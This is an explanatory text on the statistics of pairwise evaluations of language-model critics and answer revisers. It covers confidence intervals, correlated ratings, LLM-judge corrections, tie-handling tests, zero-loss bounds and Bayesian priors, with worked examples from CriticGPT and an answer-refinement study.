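With 50 decided pairs, the smallest significant result is 33 wins, or 66%. If the true rate is 60%, a study of this size will reach 33 wins only about 24% of the time, and whenever it does, it will overstate the preference by at least six points. Shepherd's 66.3% on CritiqueEval may be partly exaggerated in the same way, since it stands out because it is the highest of seven results.

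Studies that compare average scores instead of wins also need large samples. In an example from Miller, two models' scores on the same questions are moderately correlated, and researchers would need about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. This is realistic when a computer marks the answers, but the human critics in the CriticGPT study took around fifty minutes per critique, not counting the time needed to compare critiques.

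### CriticGPT's intervals at 95%

McAleese and colleagues reported 69% intervals for their three comparisons on natural bugs. Multiplying the margins by about 1.93 gives 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Win rate | Printed 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% | 58.4% to 67.2% |
| People helped by CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% | 55.8% to 65.0% |
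| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% | 56.7% to 68.7% |

All three intervals stay well above 50%. The 2.4-point gap between CriticGPT alone and people with its help is much less certain. If the two rates came from independent samples, the 95% margin for the gap would be more than 6 points. The margin may be smaller because both rates come from the same set of buggy programs, and a program that is hard for unaided reviewers probably raises both. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each item, which cancels whatever the two sides have in common. Without those item-level results, we can't tell from the printed rates whether raters preferred CriticGPT alone to the teams.

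The table doesn't include the number of comparisons, but we can estimate it from the printed margin of 2.3 points. That margin is about one standard error, and about 450 independent comparisons without ties would produce an error of that size. The real number could be larger if several comparisons involved the same program.

McAleese and colleagues bootstrapped their intervals but don't say whether they resampled programs or single comparisons. If they resampled single comparisons, the intervals could be too narrow. But the standard error would have to be nearly three times as large for the first interval to reach 50%, so the preference for CriticGPT over human critics probably holds either way.

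### Why 300 ratings can be worth 150

Suppose three raters each judge the same 100 pairs of critiques, which makes 300 ratings. If one critic happens to do unusually well on a particular program, all three raters are likely to notice, and their ratings will move together. Statisticians describe this with the *within-item correlation*, which is 0 if ratings of one item are no more alike than ratings of different items, and 1 if they are identical. With *n* items, *m* raters per item and a correlation of *r*, the ratings carry as much information as

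*nm* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, this is 300 ÷ 2, or 150. When each side wins half the time and there are no ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that two raters agree on 75% of pairs, so it isn't an extreme case.

| Raters for each of 100 items | Ratings collected | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
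| No limit | No limit | 200 |

Researchers who treated the 300 ratings as independent would report a 95% margin of error of about 5.7 points around an even result, when the correct margin is 8. They would get a much more precise estimate by collecting one rating on each of 300 different items, if they had that many. Using several raters per item is still useful for measuring agreement, and the extra ratings add more information when agreement is low. With 60% agreement, the correlation between raters is only 0.2, and the 300 ratings are worth about 214 independent ones.

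Miller describes the same limit for models that answer each question several times. Repeated answers reduce the random variation within questions but not the variation between questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference that researchers could detect with 80% power falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answers each question ten times instead of once. By the same formula, unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

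The simplest remedy is to average the ratings of each item and treat the averages as the data. When items have different numbers of ratings or come in larger groups, researchers can use *clustered standard errors*. They multiply each result's deviation from the overall average by the deviation of every other result in the same group. The sum of these products measures how much the results vary together, and the standard error grows with it. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. The ordinary formula therefore overstated the amount of information in the data by a factor of about nine.

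*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a supposed 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can correct standard errors for grouped results. All of its methods have been available for decades, yet many reports still leave out error bars.

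Another remedy is to bootstrap whole items. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* to compare two ways of giving instructions for a story. A model either received all the instructions at once or wrote a draft after the first instruction and revised it as each new one arrived. Three raters scored both stories in each of 50 pairs from 1 to 5, which gave 300 ratings for most qualities.

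The researchers averaged the three ratings of each story, then resampled the 50 pairs. For structure, stories written from complete instructions scored an average of 0.53 points higher than their counterparts, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.74. They scored higher in 35 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 5. The raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20, but the difference was still large enough to detect.

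For originality, the same stories won 27 pairs, lost 18 and tied 5, which gives a sign-test p-value of about 0.23. The interval for the average difference ran from −0.007 to 0.380, barely including zero. The sign test gives weaker evidence of a difference here because it counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. When researchers also have scores, the size of the differences can add useful information.

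Bowyer and colleagues found that the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples items, gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few items. Clustered standard errors also performed poorly in their small simulated samples. In the study of stories, the same three people judged every pair, so resampling the pairs shows how the result might change with other stories but not with other raters.

To allow for both, researchers can fit a model with item and rater effects. In a simple version for comparisons without ties,

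log-odds that a rater prefers A = overall preference + item effect + rater effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. The item effect is positive if A did unusually well on that item, and the rater effect is positive if that person tends to favour A. Researchers assume that each kind of effect follows a bell curve and estimate its spread from the data, so the uncertainty in the overall preference accounts for how new items and new raters would vary. Three raters are too few to estimate the spread of rater effects reliably, so such a study can show little about raters in general.

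*BayesJudge* (2026) goes further by allowing ties. Each item has its own probabilities of a verdict for A, a tie or a verdict for B, and each rater has a table of how often they report one verdict in place of another. The paper also includes language models as judges, which see every pair in both orders. A preference for the first position pushes their two verdicts in opposite directions, so the statistical model can separate it from a preference for one text.

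### Adding judgements from a model

A language model can judge thousands of pairs for much less than people would cost. In the simplest version, researchers rely on the model's verdicts and ask people to check a few. Singh and colleagues did this with 30 pairs of stories, each judged by one person. With "tie" as a third option, the model agreed with people on which story followed the instructions better in 63% of cases, but on which was better written in only 40%. The lower figure is a reason not to trust the model on quality, but with only 30 pairs it is imprecise, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 25% to 58%.

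*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human judgements to correct the model's result as well as to check it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). For a win rate, the estimate is

model's win rate on the pairs that people didn't judge + (human win rate − model's win rate) on the pairs that people did judge

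Suppose a model picks critic A's critique in 70% of 2,000 pairs. On another 100 pairs, the model picks A's critique 68 times and people pick it 60 times. The correction is −8 points, so the estimate is 62%. If the model is biased towards long critiques and A writes long ones, the correction removes the resulting advantage, apart from sampling error. It can't remove biases that the human raters share.

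The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individual human choices. If it predicts them poorly, the correction is so noisy that researchers would do better to ignore the model. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model's judgements less weight when they predict human choices badly. For each method, the table shows how many human judgements researchers would need without the model to match the precision of 100 human judgements with it. The table assumes unlimited model judgements, no ties, and an even split between the two sides for both people and the model.

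| Agreement between model and people | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 79 | 116 |
| 75% | 100 | 133 |
| 85% | 167 | 196 |
| 90% | 250 | 278 |

The first row is close to what current models achieve on ordinary chatbot answers. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's choices with 39,716 human preferences between two answers, excluding ties, and found 68.34% agreement. At that level, for every 100 human judgements, even unlimited model verdicts would add the equivalent of only about 16 more. Agreement might be higher for critiques with a reference flaw, since the judge would have something definite to check. The method would then be more useful.

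The pairs that people judge must also be a random sample of all the pairs, or researchers must know how likely each pair was to be chosen and adjust for it. If they send people only the pairs on which the model is unsure, the simple correction will describe the model's errors on hard pairs and misstate the overall win rate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most work assumes earlier preferences don't affect the sampling plan. It extends the method to rankings in which earlier results influence which models people compare next.

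*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests such corrections on a more realistic scale. It uses Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. The researchers treated a random 10% of the human votes as known, only 41 to 49 per pair, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. With 49 votes and no model judgments, a 90% interval around an even result extends about 12 percentage points on each side. If GPT-5.2 agreed with these voters 68% of the time, the best weighting would reduce that to about 11.

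## What happens when most outcomes fall into one category?

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find the sentences in a long answer that leave out needed information and to explain what is missing. Another model then revised the answer using this feedback. In a test where raters compared 50 pairs of answers, one side lost none of the comparisons, but it won only nine (18%) and tied the other 41.

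Three raters compared refined answers with the originals on questions from three collections. One collection, ASQA, consists of ambiguous factual questions, and its original answers combine several sources to cover the possible meanings. The published percentages cover 50 ASQA questions. If each question produced one verdict, the percentages convert to these counts for the refined answers.

| Question for raters | Wins | Ties | Losses | Strict win rate | Half-tie win rate | Sign test *p* |
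|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more comprehensive? | 9 | 41 | 0 | 18% | 59% | 0.004 |
| Which answer is better overall? | 30 | 0 | 20 | 60% | 60% | 0.20 |

Although comprehensiveness has a much lower strict win rate than overall preference, its result is hard to explain by chance. The nine wins are good evidence that the method makes some ASQA answers more comprehensive. But raters saw no such gain on the other 41, so the method will probably make no difference to the comprehensiveness of most similar answers. The overall preference is less certain, because its 95% Wilson interval runs from 46% to 72%, which includes both an even split and a strong preference for the refined answers.

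The two results are also more compatible than they look. The overall results contain no ties, so raters apparently had to choose a side. If they preferred the refined answer on the nine questions where it was more comprehensive and chose at random on the other 41, the refined answers would win 29.5 times on average, close to the observed 30. The raters' agreement score on ASQA was 0.86 for comprehensiveness but only 0.02 for overall preference, which is consistent with a lot of guessing, but also with real differences in taste. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that raters struggled because an ambiguous question can have several correct answers.

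### Dividing by zero losses

With nine wins and no losses, the win–loss ratio is 9 ÷ 0, which is infinite. The decided win rate is 100%, but it is based on only nine pairs. If the true rate were 66.4%, nine wins in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time, since 0.664⁹ is about 0.025. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from about 66% to 100%, so the true ratio could be as low as about two wins for each loss.

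The normal approximation gives a useless interval here, from 100% to 100%, because the standard error formula multiplies the win rate by the loss rate, which is zero. Bootstrapping the nine decided pairs fails in the same way, since no resample can contain a loss if the original sample has none.

Net preference avoids the problem because it is a difference, here 18 points. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* also mentions reporting a difference instead of a ratio when nobody in one group of patients falls ill. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* says researchers can and should still calculate an interval for the ratio, but warns that with small samples the interval depends on the method used to calculate it.

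### How many losses could the sample have missed?

No losses in 50 comparisons doesn't mean that losses never happen. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a simple upper limit for small medical trials in which nobody suffers a side effect. If the true loss rate is *x*, the chance of seeing no loss in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

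upper 95% limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 comparisons, the limit is 5.8%. A common shortcut, the *rule of three*, divides 3 by *n* and gives 6%. Both are one-sided limits, which put the whole 5% risk of error on one side because a loss rate can't fall below zero.

Researchers can also use the formula to plan a study. Carter and Woolson consider a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. The table applies the same reasoning to losses in paired comparisons, at 95% confidence.

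| Loss rate to rule out | Comparisons needed, all without a loss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum sizes, because a single loss raises the limit. If the true loss rate is 0.5%, a study with 299 comparisons has only a 22% chance of containing no losses. With one loss, researchers would need 473 comparisons to keep the limit at 1%.

Rare losses matter most when a model revises answers that are already right. Suppose a model revises 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If it fixes half of the wrong answers and spoils 5.8% of the right ones, it fixes 50 and spoils 52. A test with no losses on 50 correct answers couldn't rule out that rate. The harm could also be greater than the count suggests, because the user would have had a correct answer if the model hadn't revised it.

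The limit covers only losses that raters would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If raters notice only half of the spoiled answers, a limit of 5.8% on recorded losses means the true rate could be nearly 12%. On ASQA, raters recorded no losses when they judged comprehensiveness, but 20 on the same number of questions when they judged the answers overall. An answer that gains information rarely becomes less comprehensive, even if some of the new information is wrong.

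### Should a test drop the ties, split them or keep them?

Statisticians have argued about ties in the sign test for decades. *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests* (Dey, Manjourides and Randles, 2019) gives the example of a drug that might affect patients' heart rates. After 30 minutes, the rate had risen in 15 patients, fallen in three and stayed the same in two. The usual sign test drops the two ties and gives a *p* of 0.0075, and it would give the same *p* if 12 or 1,200 patients had shown no change instead of two.

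The argument for dropping ties is that patients with no change favour neither side when researchers want to know whether rises are more common than falls. Dey and colleagues accept this, but they think most researchers want to know about a typical patient. For that question, a tie is evidence that the drug does nothing. Their test therefore requires evidence that more than half of all patients changed in the same direction. Its *p* rises from 0.0075 with no ties to 0.022 with two and 0.57 with 12.

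Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, trace the older idea of splitting ties to Dixon and Mood, who added half the ties to the wins and then treated every comparison as a coin toss. This keeps every item in the data, as the half-tie win rate does. But a tie always adds exactly half a win, while a coin toss adds either one or none, so the test assumes far more random variation than the data contain. The ASQA result becomes 29.5 wins in 50, and *p* is 0.20 if researchers round up or 0.32 if they round down. The half-tie win rate is fine if researchers use its proper standard error, which is 2.7 points here, so 59% is more than three standard errors above an even split.

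Bian and colleagues propose a *trinomial test*, which keeps wins, ties and losses as three separate outcomes. It uses the lead, *d*, which is the number of wins minus the number of losses. If wins and losses are equally likely and *t* is the chance of a tie, the probability of a given lead in *n* comparisons is

P(*d*) = Σ *n*! ÷ [(*d* + *k*)! *k*! (*n* − *d* − 2*k*)!] × ((1 − *t*)/2)^(*d* + 2*k*) × *t*^(*n* − *d* − 2*k*)

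where *k* is the number of losses and the sum covers every possible value of *k*. Researchers estimate *t* from the observed share of ties, which is 0.82 on ASQA. Adding up the probabilities of all leads of nine or more gives 0.0024, and doubling this for the other direction gives a *p* of about 0.005.

The sign test treats the number of ties as fixed, while the trinomial test allows it to vary between samples. This makes almost no difference on ASQA, but it can matter in very small samples. With four wins, six ties and no losses, the one-sided *p* is 0.063 from the sign test and 0.038 from the trinomial test, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level only under the trinomial test.

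| Treatment of the 41 ties | Question | *p* for 9 wins, 41 ties, 0 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | When raters see a difference, do they favour one side? | 0.004 |
| Kept as a third outcome | Over all comparisons, are wins and losses equally likely? | 0.005 |
| Split and treated as coin tosses | Would one side win more often if a coin settled each tie? | 0.20 or 0.32 |
| Counted against a difference | Does one side win more than half of all comparisons? | close to 1 |

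All four methods give a *p* of 0.20 for the overall preferences, because that result has no ties. For comprehensiveness, a *p* of 0.004 and a *p* close to 1 are both correct, because the methods test different questions. The feedback seems to help more often than it harms, but the typical ASQA answer becomes no more comprehensive. Researchers should therefore choose the question before they see the results.

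Some machine learning researchers have used the trinomial test. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) used it because many participants had no preference between two kinds of model. Bian and colleagues ran simulations with ten comparisons, half of them ties. When the true split was 45% wins to 5% losses, the trinomial test detected the difference 53% of the time and the sign test 35%. Part of this advantage arises because the sign test is too cautious in small samples. When there was no real difference, the sign test gave a false alarm only 1.3% of the time and the trinomial test 3.3%, although both were allowed 5%.

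Their claim of a substantial advantage in large samples is less convincing, because the theorem behind it applies only when the sign test would detect the difference less than half the time. Above that point, the same formulas give the sign test a slight advantage. Earlier work also suggests that no method is best for every purpose. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, claimed to show that a test that accounts for ties is the most powerful in large samples. Irle and Klosener (1980), in *Note on the Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, corrected this result and showed that for certain hypotheses no sign test is the most powerful in every case.

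### Tables with nearly empty cells

Researchers often use a chi-squared test to check whether outcomes differ between two groups of items. For each cell of a table, they calculate the count they would expect if the groups had the same rates, then add up

(observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

The p-value comes from a smooth curve that approximates the distribution of this sum. A common rule is to trust the approximation only if the expected counts are at least five.

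The problem arises in the other two collections in the ASQA study, where raters nearly always preferred the refined answer overall. On ELI5, drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", they preferred it in all 50 comparisons. On HaluQuestQA, the researchers' own set of Reddit questions with answers by people and GPT-4, they preferred it in 92.16%, which fits 47 wins and four losses in 51 comparisons, not the stated 50.

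The chi-squared test relies on an approximation that is unreliable here, because the expected number of losses is only about two in each collection. For four losses in 51 comparisons against none in 50, it gives a *p* of 0.043, which would normally count as significant. *Fisher's exact test* avoids the approximation by counting the ways four losses could fall among the 101 comparisons. By chance, all four would fall in the HaluQuestQA group 6.1% of the time and all four in the ELI5 group 5.6% of the time, so *p* is about 0.12. The apparent difference between the collections came mostly from the approximation.

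If an outcome never occurs in either group, its expected count is zero and the chi-squared formula divides by zero. This happens with losses on comprehensiveness, since no collection had any. Researchers can leave the empty category out of the test, but they should still report it, because the absence of losses is part of the result.

A chi-squared test also ignores the order of the outcomes, and would give the same *p* if someone swapped the labels "win" and "loss". *Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference* (2026) presents a method that uses the order. In one of its examples, from Cohen and Sackrowitz (1998), five people in the control group got worse, 11 stayed the same and one got better, while in the treatment group three got worse, eight stayed the same and four got better. Four of the six expected counts are below five. The method tests whether treatment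 shifts people towards the better outcomes, which is closer to what researchers want to know than whether the two groups differ in any way. It would suit a comparison of two critics that had each faced the same rival on different answers.

### Infinite strengths

The Bradley–Terry model can't give a finite estimate of a system's strength if the system never loses. With ties left out, the probability of the ASQA result, nine wins and no losses, is (*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*))⁹, where *a* is the strength of the refined answers and *b* that of the originals. This probability keeps rising as *a* grows, so no finite value of *a* fits best. The models of Davidson and of Rao and Kupper have the same problem, although they include the ties. Counting each tie as half a win and half a loss gives a finite lead of 63 Elo points, but only because it adds 20.5 losses that no rater recorded.

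Software may hide an infinite rating, because a program that searches for the best-fitting strengths will print a large finite number that depends on when it stopped. Infinite ratings can also occur within a bootstrap even if the original data contain a loss. With one loss in 50 comparisons, about 36% of the new samples will leave it out and give an infinite rating.

One remedy is a *penalised fit*, in which researchers subtract a larger penalty from the fit the further apart the strengths are. The simplest way to get this effect is to add a few imaginary results. The table shows what happens when they add equal numbers of imaginary wins and losses to the nine real wins.

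| Imaginary wins and losses, each | Strength ratio | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.1 | 91 | 784 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 400 |

The lead nearly halves when the imaginary results change from a tenth of a win and a tenth of a loss to one of each, so it depends more on the penalty than on the answers. The lower end of the exact interval for the decided win rate corresponds to about 118 points, so "at least about 118" is a more honest summary than any of the four figures.

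### Nine wins, 41 ties and a prior

Bayesian researchers can use a *Dirichlet prior*, a starting distribution for the true shares of wins, ties and losses that works much like a small set of earlier results. If the prior adds one imaginary result to each outcome, the counts of 9 wins, 41 ties and 0 losses become 10, 42 and 1, and the expected loss rate is 1 ÷ 53, or 1.9%.

| Imaginary results for each outcome | Expected win share | Expected loss share | Upper 95% limit for losses |
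|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 18.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The win share barely changes, and the probability that wins are more common than losses is at least 99.9% with every prior. But the expected loss share varies almost tenfold. None of the three priors favours one outcome over another, so researchers could choose the one that makes losses look rarest and still describe it as neutral.

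Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in medical examples. They recommend priors based on real knowledge. If a similar reviser had spoiled four of 100 correct answers in an earlier study, researchers could add those results to 50 new ones that had no losses and expect a loss rate of 4 ÷ 150, or 2.7%. Readers may object that the two revisers differ, but they can see where the number came from.

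Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a cautious upper limit as if it were the best estimate. The daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the rule-of-three upper limit for false positives, which made the illness look less likely than the 5.3% calculated with the average from a prior based on expert advice.

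The same distinction matters for the 1,000 revised answers. If the loss rate is at its upper limit, the reviser spoils 52 correct answers and fixes 50 wrong ones, so it seems slightly harmful. At the expected loss rate of 1.9%, it spoils about 17, for a net gain of 33 correct answers. Researchers need the expected rate to estimate the average benefit and the upper limit to judge how much harm the reviser could do.

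### When few answers are flawless

An overall win rate also depends on the mix of items. Sachdeva and colleagues report that raters preferred their refined answers in about 84% of comparisons, the average of 92% on HaluQuestQA, 60% on ASQA and 100% on ELI5. If 80% of the questions had resembled ASQA and 10% had resembled each of the other two datasets, the average would have been about 67% with the same method and raters.

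The mix of flawed and flawless answers can matter even more for critics. Suppose critic A finds many real flaws but also invents some, while critic B is more cautious. Raters compare them on 200 answers, only 20 of which are flawless.

| Answers | A wins | Ties | A loses | A's half-tie win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 flawed | 108 | 36 | 36 | 70% |
| 20 flawless | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20% |
| All 200 | 110 | 40 | 50 | 65% |

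The overall rate of 65% makes A look clearly better, but it comes almost entirely from flawed answers. If *f* is the share of flawless answers where someone plans to use the critic, A's expected rate is

(1 − *f*) × 70% + *f* × 20%

The two critics do equally well when 40% of answers are flawless. If 80% are flawless, A's rate falls to 30%, and B is the better choice.

That 30% is less precise than the original 65% because it depends mainly on 20 comparisons. Its 95% margin of error is about 12 points, compared with 5 or 6 for the overall rate. If researchers had collected 100 flawed and 100 flawless answers and found the same rates in each group, the margin around 30% would be only about 5 points. They should therefore choose enough items of each kind to measure both rates well, then weight the rates to match the intended use.

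Researchers can also conclude less from an absence of losses when a group is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies within subgroups. If A had lost none of its 20 comparisons on flawless answers, its true loss rate there could still be about 14%. Adding up such limits from several groups compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

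Sorting the answers into flawed and flawless is uncertain. A tie between an original and a refined answer doesn't show that the original was flawless. On ASQA, 82% of comparisons tied on comprehensiveness, but an automatic error detector reported mistakes in 35% of the original answers. If some answers in the flawless group contain unnoticed flaws, raters may mark A down for finding them. An expert could check the answers on which A lost, but checking only those would find the corrections that help A and miss those that help B. Checking a random sample of the whole group would give a fairer estimate of how often the label is wrong.
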